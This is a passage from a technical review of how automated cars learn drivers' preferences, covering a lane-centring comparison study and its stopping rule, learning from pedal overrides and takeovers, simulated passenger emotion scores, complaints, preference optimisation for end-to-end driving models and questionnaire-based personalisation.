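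With a higher β, the program treats the driver as more reliable, so the surprising answer changes its estimate more. In the earlier example, the driver's recordings wrongly suggested a brisk taste. With β fixed at 1, one answer in favour of the comfortable trajectory, B, lowered the probability of the brisk type only from 0.90 to 0.74, and the program would still have predicted A. If β rises in steps of 1, the prediction changes to B at β = 3, where the probability of the brisk type is 0.12. This corrects the estimate quickly if the driver really prefers B, but if the driver pressed the wrong button, one mistake has taken most of the probability away from the correct type.

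A surprising answer could equally mean that the driver is inconsistent, in which case β should fall. The researchers capped the increase to limit the damage from mistakes, but they don't report testing the step against a fixed β. In simulations with their traffic-rule method, Karagulle and colleagues found that when the program relied too heavily on the answers, the learned weights matched almost all of them but did poorly on questions it hadn't asked.

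### A favourite and a challenger

Each query sets the driver's favourite so far against a challenger from the pool. Usually the challenger is the trajectory that the model ranks highest, leaving out the favourite. Sometimes it is a random one, so that the program doesn't keep testing only what it already believes. The chance of a random draw shrinks with each query:

ε = ε₀(1 − γ)ⁿ

where n is the number of the query, ε₀ the starting value and γ the decay rate. With ε₀ = 1 and a made-up γ of 0.3, the chance is 49% at the second query, 17% at the fifth and 6% at the eighth. The researchers don't report the decay rate they used.

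The program picks the ride the driver is most likely to enjoy. It never calculates how much information an answer would provide, despite the words "informative query" in the paper's title. This spares the driver many bad rides, but it also leads to comparisons between two good trajectories that are hard to rank, and people are more likely to contradict themselves on those.

Questioning ends when the driver and the model agree. From the fifth query on, the program checks whether the driver's current favourite is also the trajectory that the model ranks first of all 30. Three matches in a row end the session, and a mismatch sets the count back to zero. An invented session might go like this:

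| Query | Favourite so far | Challenger | Driver prefers | Model's first choice afterwards | Matches in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 km/h, centre | 40 km/h, outside | 20, centre | Not checked | – |
| 2 | 20, centre | 30, inside (random) | 30, inside | Not checked | – |
| 3 | 30, inside | 40, centre (random) | 30, inside | Not checked | – |
| 4 | 30, inside | 30, centre | 30, centre | Not checked | – |
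| 5 | 30, centre | 20, slightly inside | 30, centre | 30, slightly inside | 0 |
| 6 | 30, centre | 30, slightly inside | 30, slightly inside | 30, slightly inside | 1 |
| 7 | 30, slightly inside | 40, slightly inside | 30, slightly inside | 30, slightly inside | 2 |
| 8 | 30, slightly inside | 30, slightly outside | 30, slightly inside | 30, slightly inside | 3, stop |

After the fifth query, the model's top-ranked trajectory is one the driver hasn't tried, so it becomes the next challenger, and the driver prefers it. Two more challengers fail to beat it, and the session ends. The driver has ridden nine of the 30 trajectories. Only the model's estimate supports the conclusion that none of the other 21 is better.

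### What happened with 29 people

The participants sat in a simulator that didn't move while a controller drove the car. The 15 inexperienced drivers averaged less than 1,000 km a year, and the 14 experienced ones more than 20,000. The number of queries had a standard deviation of 4.6. Without the person who gave conflicting answers and needed 27 queries, the average would have been about 10.5. Experienced drivers needed 9.7 queries on average and inexperienced ones 12.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

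The final model matched 85% of the answers about overall preference, 75% of those about comfort, 68% of those about safety and 64% of those about efficiency.

Each person then rode four more times, on the trajectories that the model ranked first, second, fifteenth and last. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they liked the way the car drove, they gave average ratings of 6.48, 5.31, 3.69 and 2.93. To measure how well the two orders agreed, the researchers used

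consistency = [sign(a − b) + sign(b − c) + sign(c − d)] / 3

where a to d are one person's four ratings in the model's order, and the sign is 1, 0 or −1. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete reversal −1. The average was 0.74, which is what the group would score if about two people in five had one neighbouring pair the wrong way round and everyone else had none.

These are good results for a short session, and the drop from the second-ranked ride to the fifteenth is too large to be due to chance. But all 29 people used the same method, so the study can't show how much of the success came from the learning.

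### Twelve rides out of thirty

Picking one trajectory out of 30 takes about 4.9 bits, so eleven comparisons are not surprisingly few. A much simpler method would also do well with so small a pool. Suppose the program learned nothing and drew each challenger at random without repeats, and the driver always kept the better ride. After eleven comparisons the driver would have tried 12 of the 30 trajectories. The best of 12 random draws has an average rank of (30 + 1)/(12 + 1), or about 2.4, and an 80% chance of being one of the driver's three favourites in the whole pool. Real drivers make mistakes and would do somewhat worse, but a high rating for the final favourite is still weak evidence that the model helped to find it.

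The figure of eleven also leaves out the practice session. Before the experiment, each person compared four pairs of trajectories, repeating rides as often as they liked, and described the differences. If they missed a difference, the researchers pointed it out and had them compare the pair again. The practice took at least eight rides, on top of about 12 for the queries. The owner of a new car would have no researcher to point out missed differences, and might well give less consistent answers.

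People also gave four answers for each comparison, about 44 in an average session, and the answers about efficiency may have added little. People rated the four final rides similarly for efficiency, between 4.55 and 5.24, and the consistency score for efficiency was only 0.11.

### How much the 85% is worth

The 85% measures how well the model fits the answers the program used to build it. Part of that fit is automatic, because when a session ends, the model ranks the driver's favourite above everything else in the pool. It therefore matches every comparison the favourite won, except any it rates as too close to call. If the favourite had won six of eleven comparisons, an overall figure of 85% would mean that the model matched only about two thirds of the other five.

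A model with enough weights can also fit answers that follow no pattern. If a driver answered seven questions by tossing a coin, three weights that can be positive or negative would typically fit all seven answers about a third of the time, and nine such weights would always fit them. This study fits only the three upper weights to the overall answers, but it fits the nine lower weights to closely related answers about the same rides.

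Only testing a model on new questions can show whether it has learned a preference, and other driving studies suggest how much its accuracy might drop. In the first traffic-rule study by Karagulle and colleagues, accuracy at the stop sign was about four percentage points lower on new answers than on the training answers, and at the pedestrian crossing it was hardly lower. In their later study, which asked far fewer questions, accuracy was 15 points lower on new answers. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. If the lane-centring model's accuracy also dropped by 15 points, it would predict about 70% of new answers correctly.

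The ratings are better evidence than the fit because people gave them after the questioning was over. However, the 6.48 for the first-ranked trajectory is for a ride the person had already chosen, usually several times. The stopping rule guarantees this by requiring the driver's favourite to match the model's first choice. One of the three steps in the consistency score is therefore almost certain to be right. A model that got this step right and chose at random on the other two would still average 0.33.

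The ratings of 5.31, 3.69 and 2.93 for the other three rides are more informative, because many people would not have tried all of these before. They suggest that the model had learned something about trajectories outside the comparisons, but what it learned may not have been specific to each person. If nearly everyone dislikes the same few trajectories, such as those that run close to the edge of the lane, a single model for all 29 people could also have ranked them near the bottom. The researchers could have checked this by asking each person to ride the trajectory ranked first for someone else.

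### Stopping too soon

Taken literally, the stopping rule starts checking after the fourth query and requires three matches, so it can't end a session before the seventh. Six of the 29 people finished within seven queries, the earliest the rule allowed, and the other 23 averaged at least 12.

So the average depends partly on the settings. If Ran and colleagues had started checking after eight queries instead of four, nobody could have finished before the eleventh. If they had required one match instead of three, some people could have finished after the fifth. They chose these values from experience and recommend studying them further.

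The researchers say the program stopped early when it happened to find a person's favourite and then picked its own top-ranked trajectories as the first few challengers. They accept that stopping early can leave a driver with a trajectory that isn't the best, and they call for a way to guarantee enough exploration.

The rule is weak because the driver and the model don't reach agreement independently. The driver's answers shape the model, and the model chooses which rides the driver judges. If both settle early on slow trajectories, the model proposes more of them, the driver picks the best, and the number of matches grows. Finishing by comparing the favourite with two very different trajectories that the driver has never tried would take two more rides and catch some of the worst errors.

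Karagulle and colleagues stop asking questions when the program reaches 99% belief in one set of weights, a rule that at least measures its remaining uncertainty. They also proved a limit on how far the chosen weights can be from those that best fit the answers. For the setting they used with people, that limit guarantees agreement on only about 56% of the questions asked. In practice, failing to reach the 99% threshold was a more useful warning of a poor result.

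Ran and colleagues also respond to doubts about their rule by arguing that in a car sold to the public, a satisfied driver could stop asking for alternatives, perhaps well before the eleventh comparison. The ratings make this plausible, since even the second-ranked trajectory averaged 5.31 out of 7. *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024) used a similar idea in a study where 20 people watched videos of simulated drives. The program gave three goals equal weight at first and changed the weights only when the person complained.

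Stopping when the driver is satisfied makes sense if the aim is a contented driver, but satisfaction is a poor test of whether the program has learned what the driver likes best. A driver who stops after four comparisons has tried at most five of the 30 trajectories, and may be happy with the best of those for years without knowing that they might like an untried one more.

### A favourite in one bend

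The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* distinguishes between reducing uncertainty to learn preferences accurately and managing uncertainty to make good decisions now. The lane-centring method mainly does the second. It concentrates its queries on trajectories the driver is likely to enjoy, and it stops once the top of the ranking seems settled, even if the weights are still uncertain.

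The weights hardly matter for that one bend, but they do once the road changes, because two drivers can share a favourite for different reasons. Suppose both want the car to take a bend with a radius of 30 metres at 30 km/h. One dislikes sideways acceleration, which is about 2.3 metres per second squared at that speed. The other feels comfortable at 30 km/h. In a bend with a radius of 60 metres, the first driver would accept 42 km/h, because the sideways acceleration would be the same, while the second would still want 30 km/h.

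The lane-centring program couldn't tell these drivers apart because none of its nine measurements is sideways acceleration, which the participants couldn't have felt anyway in a simulator that didn't move. The omission matters little on a single bend, where lowest speed is a fair substitute, but that substitute fails on a bend of a different radius. The formula that Haselberger and colleagues use relates the car's position in the lane to sideways acceleration, so it can be applied to bends of any radius.

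The learned weights could in principle rank trajectories for another bend, but the researchers didn't test them on one. So when they compare their about eleven queries with the 100 or so in earlier robot research, they are comparing a search for one favourite trajectory with a much larger task. Biyik and colleagues describe that task as learning weights that a planner can use to work out new trajectories.

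A carmaker may still need only a driver's favourite. A lane-centring system could store a favourite for each of several types of bend and blend between them, but each type would need its own comparisons.

### Other studies with about a dozen questions

Nobody seems to have repeated the lane-centring study or directly followed it up since 2023. In *Visual Mechanism Behind Drivers' Preference on Curve-cutting Behavior of Lane Centering Control*, Xia, Chen and colleagues from the same university group had already tried to get some of the answers without asking. They used where drivers looked in a simulator to estimate which of two paths they preferred, judged by how far each cut the bend. They started with 72 statistics about gaze and kept eight. Combining the two methods could replace some of the 44 answers, though the driver would still have to take the rides.

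The closest parallel is Karagulle and colleagues' study, which used at most 12 questions and also had a small pool of prepared trajectories. Each scenario took people less than 20 minutes, including replays and three extra questions to test the result. The study's simulations also show how an average or a median can hide difficult cases. With no limit on questions about the pedestrian crossing, the median was 10 but the mean was 18.1, because a few simulated drivers needed very many. The lane-centring participant who needed 27 queries may have been a mild case of the same problem.

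Outside driving, *CRED* (2026), a later version of Tung and colleagues' work on robots in imagined environments, used only six queries per task in a study with people. It aimed at the more general target, since the researchers compared the learned reward function with the correct one. But they had told participants what to prefer, such as a delivery route that avoids asphalt roads, which makes six answers much easier to interpret than they would be from a driver who is still working out what they like.

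### Which part saves the most

The small pool probably reduces the driver's work the most. The driver chooses among 30 prepared options instead of searching through everything a car could do, and the calculation with random challengers suggests that this alone would bring most drivers close to their favourite in eleven comparisons. Keeping the favourite from one query to the next comes second, because it nearly halves the number of rides. The model, the extra questions and the rising β may well help too, but the study doesn't show how much.

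A modest experiment could settle this. Researchers could give every participant 12 rides and vary only how the program chooses the challengers. One group would get challengers picked at random, without a model, another would get challengers from a model trained only on overall preferences, and a third would get the full method with four questions per pair. On another day, each person would ride and rate all 30 trajectories in random order, without knowing which one the program had picked. These ratings would show where each person's final favourite ranked, and at a minute a ride, collecting them would take half an hour.

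The model would be worth keeping if the full method's favourites ranked clearly higher than those found with random challengers. Otherwise, a carmaker could drop the model and let the driver try a dozen rides.

A fourth group should have two dials, one for speed in the bend and one for position in the lane, since little else varies in the pool. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) cites earlier work in which people settled on stable preferences when they adjusted a car's driving style themselves through an intuitive interface. With only ten paths and three speeds, a driver using the dials might find a favourite in fewer than eleven rides.

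## Learning without questioning the driver

Drivers often correct a car without being asked. If it takes a bend too slowly, they press the accelerator, and if it comes too close to a lorry, they brake. Such an intervention, also called an override or a takeover, adds no questions to the drive. It also shows what speed the driver chose, which a comparison can't. A car could instead monitor its passenger's reactions, wait for complaints, or rely on a large model trained on other people's driving. But a pedal press or a frown is more ambiguous than an answer to a specific question, because the program has to infer what prompted it.

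### Correcting the car on a familiar road

Schwager and colleagues worked with a driving function that uses map data to slow the car for bends and speed limits. Their earlier research on real roads found that drivers mostly intervened because they wanted a different speed, not because of traffic, and that drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied. Drivers also intervened at particular places, such as one bend on their commute but not a similar one elsewhere. Their program therefore changes the car's speed only where the driver has intervened and doesn't estimate general weights.

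It doesn't simply replay what the driver did, because people react late and then overreact. To allow for the delay, it stretches the correction backwards:

d′ = d − 0.5(d_end − d)

Here d is a position on the road and d_end is where the driver released the pedal. If the driver pressed the accelerator at 200 metres and released it at 300, the correction starts at 150. The program limits this shift to three seconds of driving. To allow for the overreaction, it averages the driver's speed with the car's own:

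new speed = (old speed + driver's speed) / 2

The car uses the new speed on the next drive. Suppose the car takes an empty stretch at 70 km/h and the driver wants 90. If the driver accelerates to 90 every time, the car's speed rises to 80, then 85, then 87.5. But a driver who doesn't mind a difference of 6 km/h will stop pressing at 85, and the car will stay there. Overrides therefore bring the car to a speed the driver tolerates, which may not be the speed the driver likes best. Asking the driver to compare 85 and 90 could reveal that preference.

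In the test, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre rural road in a moving simulator. After two practice drives, they made three drives with the ordinary function and three with the learning one. In each set, they could intervene on the first two drives but not on the last. The learning function started with the corrections from the second ordinary drive.

| Average result | Ordinary function | Learning function |
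|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds (out of 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share with a change to the set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

All of these differences were significant, and 40 of the 43 people rated the learned speeds higher. The evidence is unusually direct, because the people who made the corrections then drove with the result. However, everyone tried the learning function second, when they knew the road and the simulator better. Part of the improvement also came from simply saving the driver's changes to the set speed, which a carmaker could do without any averaging or stretching. The ordinary function discards a change at the next speed limit, so the driver has to make it again, while the learning function copies it for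 the next drive.

Some participants had pressed a pedal by accident, and they found it irritating to undo what the car had learned from it. Many also wanted the car to explain its speed. The display might show a legal limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Mainly for this reason, several people who preferred the learned speeds still rated the ordinary function higher overall.

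### What an override means

The simulated road, unlike real roads, contained no situations that forced a driver to take over, so Schwager and colleagues could treat every intervention as a preference. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They kept only the 6,206 that happened while the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. In the others, the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, or the reason was unclear.

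Many of the remaining takeovers had little to do with the driver's preferences. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The car is then recording a driver getting out of a dangerous situation, and a program shouldn't learn that gap as the driver's preferred following distance.

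Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the video showed the vehicle, but the recorded signals omitted it, included it late or didn't match the video. A driver who brakes in this situation may be making up for something the car failed to detect. If the program treats the braking as a preference, the car may slow down at the same place when the road is empty.

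Schwager and colleagues propose sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats over several drives. This would filter out most accidents and emergencies, but it would slow the learning. A commuter might have to correct the car at the same bend every morning for a week.

### What silence means

If the driver doesn't intervene, the program can treat the car's behaviour as approved. Expert intervention learning, a robotics method that Schwager and colleagues describe, reinforces whatever the machine did while the person left it alone. Their own program is more cautious and leaves the speed unchanged wherever the driver doesn't intervene.

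How much a car can learn when the driver doesn't intervene depends on how readily drivers intervene. Suppose the car takes a bend slowly, and a brisk driver would override it 60% of the time, a balanced driver 20% and a gentle driver 5%. If each type starts with a probability of one third, an override raises the probability that the driver is brisk to 0.71, while no override lowers it only to 0.19. Now suppose that half the time the driver is too tired or distracted to intervene at all. An override still raises the probability to 0.71, but no override lowers it only to 0.27, because the car can't distinguish a satisfied driver from one who is tired, distracted or has given up correcting it.

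In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict how a driver will want to accelerate when overtaking, based on the traffic just before the manoeuvre. One driver made three round trips on a French motorway: one with adaptive cruise control and no overriding, one driving manually, and one with the cruise control on but free to override it by pressing the accelerator. The researchers recorded 223 overtaking manoeuvres and trained the program on 140 of them, 88 manual and 52 with an override. They left out those where the system was on and the driver did not override it. The program picked the right one of three acceleration patterns in 89% of the test cases.

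Overrides alone would be misleading. All but three of the 52 overrides involved moderate or strong acceleration, while 61 of the 88 manual manoeuvres needed hardly any. The driver tended to override when stuck close behind a slower car. A program that learned only from these moments could predict that this driver always wants to accelerate hard. Including the manual drives corrected the imbalance, but it assumes that the driver wants the car to overtake the way they do themselves. The driver never rode in a car that used the predictions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have stopped overriding it.

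### Measuring how a passenger feels

Mo and colleagues replace the driver's answer with the passenger's average emotion score over each one-minute drive, and the drive with the higher average counts as the preferred one. After every eight drives, the program uses volume removal to select up to eight pairs of drives, then applies the usual Bayesian update to three weights, for speed, gentle acceleration and motion sickness.

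No human took part. The researchers wrote formulas for three passengers, using a sickness scale on which 0 means no symptoms and 10 means vomiting:

| Passenger | Emotion score at each moment |
|---|---|
| Alice | Speed |
| Bob | Speed − 2 × acceleration or braking − 3 × sideways acceleration − 4 × sickness |
| Zoey | Speed / 25 while sickness is below 1; −1,000 × sickness otherwise |

The program had 256 learning drives for each passenger at each of the three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The average improved over equal weights in seven of these nine cases, but this is limited evidence because each average comes from only four test drives. For Alice at low and medium susceptibility, only one of the four drives improved, but by enough to raise the average. For Bob at medium susceptibility, three drives improved, but the fourth fell by more than their combined gains.

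The worst failure was for Zoey at high susceptibility, where the average score fell from 0.75 to −33.25. In one of the four drives, sickness peaked at 1.08 and stayed at 1 or above for almost eight seconds. The weighted sum has no sudden drop to match the one in Zoey's score, and comparisons hide how large that drop is. That drive averaged about −135, but it would lose to a drive averaging 0.7 just as a pleasant drive averaging 0.6 would. A firm limit on predicted sickness would suit Zoey better.

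The learned weights are also hard to interpret. At high susceptibility, Bob's weight on sickness was only 0.03, even though his formula penalises sickness heavily. Gentler acceleration also reduces sickness, so the program can fit the same preferences with a weight on either acceleration or sickness. Simpler versions with only two weights each had the best score in four of the nine cases, and the full version in only one.

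The measurements would be much less reliable with real people. The simulated emotions depended only on the ride, but a real passenger may be smiling at a text message or worrying about a meeting. The method also needed more than four hours of driving for each case. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to refine driving models, mentions work with other signals from the body, including physiological measurements and EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp.

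### A separate check on safety

A passenger who enjoys speed could teach the car to take risks. Mo and colleagues guard against this by giving collision risk a fixed weight that learning can't change, and by adding a safety supervisor, a separate program that checks the planned path for the next 1.5 seconds. If the car would leave the road or come too close to another vehicle, the supervisor tries a fixed list of simple commands and picks the safe one that changes the car's speed and direction least. If none is safe, it picks the one that delays the problem longest.

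The supervisor stepped in during 1.621% of the learning frames, or about one second per minute of driving. The full method caused no collisions in 2,304 learning drives and 1,188 test drives. But the supervisor relies on predictions of what other cars will do, and on 49 occasions it found no safe command. It also doesn't protect the passenger's comfort. Emergency commands, which came from the supervisor or from a backup used when the planner failed, sometimes broke the limits on the car's motion. In the worst case, sideways acceleration reached 11.7 metres per second squared, more than five times the limit.

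### Waiting for complaints

A complaint is often clearer than an override because people can say what is wrong. In *User-Driven Adaptation*, 20 participants judged routes, not driving style. They watched a video of a recommended route on each of three maps, with four possible routes per map. After each video, they could complain that the route was too noisy, too bumpy or too long, or say only that they disliked it.

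The program then looked for new weights on travel time, surroundings and road surface. It tried to keep them close to the old ones, avoid the stretch of road that had caused the complaint, and give more weight to the quality the person had named. Complaints fell from 20 on the first map to 11 on the second and 2 on the third, while the number of people who ranked the recommended route first rose from 4 to 12 and then 19.

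This is fast learning, but the task was easy. Choosing one of four routes takes two bits of information, and a reply with five options, including "no complaints", can provide up to 2.3 bits. All the participants saw the maps with adapting recommendations, so without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the adaptation. Most importantly, the researchers invited a complaint after every route, so "no complaints" was an explicit answer and much better evidence of satisfaction than silence in a car.

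Complaints do suit people whose wishes change. The participants stated their own weights before and after the experiment, and only seven of the 20 gave the same proportions both times. One had initially disliked long routes but changed their mind after seeing how noisy and bumpy the others were. A driver can complain about today's ride without correcting everything they said last month. But a car can't work out from "too slow" whether to add 5 km/h or 20, even though "too noisy" is enough to choose between four routes.

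### Preference training for large driving models

Many developers now build end-to-end driving models, in which one large neural network turns camera images and directions into a trajectory. The network first learns to imitate recorded driving. Developers then refine it, often using pairs of trajectories in which one is marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

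loss = −log σ(β[log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))])

A is the preferred trajectory and B the rejected one. π(A) is the probability the network now gives A, and π₀(A) is the probability it gave A before the refinement. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the same curve as in the choice model for comparisons, and β controls how strongly a preference changes the network. If β is 1 and the network initially gave each trajectory a probability of 10%, the loss starts at 0.69. If training then raises A to 20% and lowers B to 5%, the loss falls to 0.22. The network learns to produce better trajectories directly, without a separate reward function or planner.

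Training a large network this way takes many pairs, and Yang and colleagues describe several ways developers have obtained them without asking drivers. DriveDPO picks the better trajectory using a score that combines safety rules with similarity to human driving. VL-DPO picks it using a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. TakeAD builds its pairs from moments when an expert took over from the car.

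These labels can make a car safer for everyone, but they don't show what one person wants. A safety rule picks the same trajectory whoever is in the car, so in the Bayesian update its label multiplies the probabilities of the brisk, balanced and gentle types by the same number. After rescaling, each type is still at one third, however many such labels are added. Labels from a vision-language model with no information about the passenger have the same problem, because they can only reflect what passengers in general would like. Yang and colleagues add that pairs are of limited use unless they involve a real trade-off, such as comfort against safety.

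Labels for driving styles come closer to personal taste. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues used rules and a vision-language model to label nearly 30,000 recorded scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative, and had people check difficult cases. Three of the four networks they tested scored better on a measure of safe driving in the right style when given these labels.

But 79.8% of the scenes were labelled normal, so a typical label provides little information. With these proportions, a label carries about 0.9 bits on average, less than one perfect answer to a comparison. It also describes how somebody drove in one scene, which isn't necessarily how they would like to be driven. When the researchers tried finer categories, the labels often became ambiguous or overlapped. The researchers leave open how to infer a real user's style from a personal profile.

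### A model that knows the driver

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attempt this with a driving model that receives a description of the driver along with the camera images. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers trained one network to turn each questionnaire into a list of numbers that matched the same person's driving better than other people's. The driving model uses this list to adjust its speed and steering. It learned from scores for how closely its actions resembled the driver's own, not from preference pairs.

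The researchers trained the model on 25 of the drivers and kept five for testing. A new driver only has to fill in the questionnaire. The researchers sorted the drivers into groups by their recorded driving and checked whether the model's driving fell into the right group. It did on 11 of 12 test routes for two drivers from the training set, and on 10 of 12 for two new drivers. Ten evaluators rated how closely the model's driving resembled these four people's recordings, and the average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

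The results are impressive for a method that doesn't require asking a new driver about individual manoeuvres. However, matching someone's group is easier than matching that person, and a questionnaire can't distinguish two people who give the same answers. The study also measured only how well the model copied people's driving, not whether any of the 30 people would have enjoyed the ride. It assumes that people want the car to drive as they do, which was wrong for many students in the 2017 driving-style study.

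The model also accepts instructions in everyday language, such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work". For each instruction and scenario, a language model proposed how much weight to give safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts reviewed the proposals. The car averaged 7.7 metres per second with aggressive instructions and 6.2 with conservative ones. For the network the model was based on, the averages were closer, at 7.7 and 7.2. With the faster driving, the share of routes the car completed successfully fell from 71.6% to 67.4%.

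The parent who hurries to work and later drives home with a sleeping child could tell the car in one sentence that something has changed. That instruction still wouldn't specify how fast this parent likes to drive when late.

### What each signal costs

| Signal | Effort for the driver | What the car may misunderstand | What it has to record | Learning speed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Two rides or clips and a choice | Mistakes, and features the designer left out | Answers | About 11 queries for one bend |
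| Overrides | A pedal press, often repeated | Traffic, accidents and silence | Driving, by location | Clear gains after one to three drives on the same road |
| Emotion scores | None | Feelings unrelated to the ride | The passenger's reactions | 256 simulated drives |
| Complaints | A few words when something is wrong | How much to change, and silence | Complaints and what caused them | Two rounds, for a choice of four routes |
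| Profile and instructions | A questionnaire, then a sentence when needed | Differences between people with similar profiles | Personal background and requests | Immediate for a new driver, after training on 25 others |

The signals that take the least effort from the driver often need the most personal data. Answers about bends reveal little about a person's life, but a speed profile tied to locations shows where someone drives and where they break the speed limit. Emotion scores may require a camera or sensor to monitor the passenger for the whole trip. Carmakers could keep such data inside the car, though a family sharing the car might still object.

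The car could also use overrides to decide when to ask a question. If a driver has accelerated through the same empty bend on two mornings, the car could ask at the next stop whether to take the bend faster from now on. One tap would show whether the driver dislikes the car's speed there or was just late for work.
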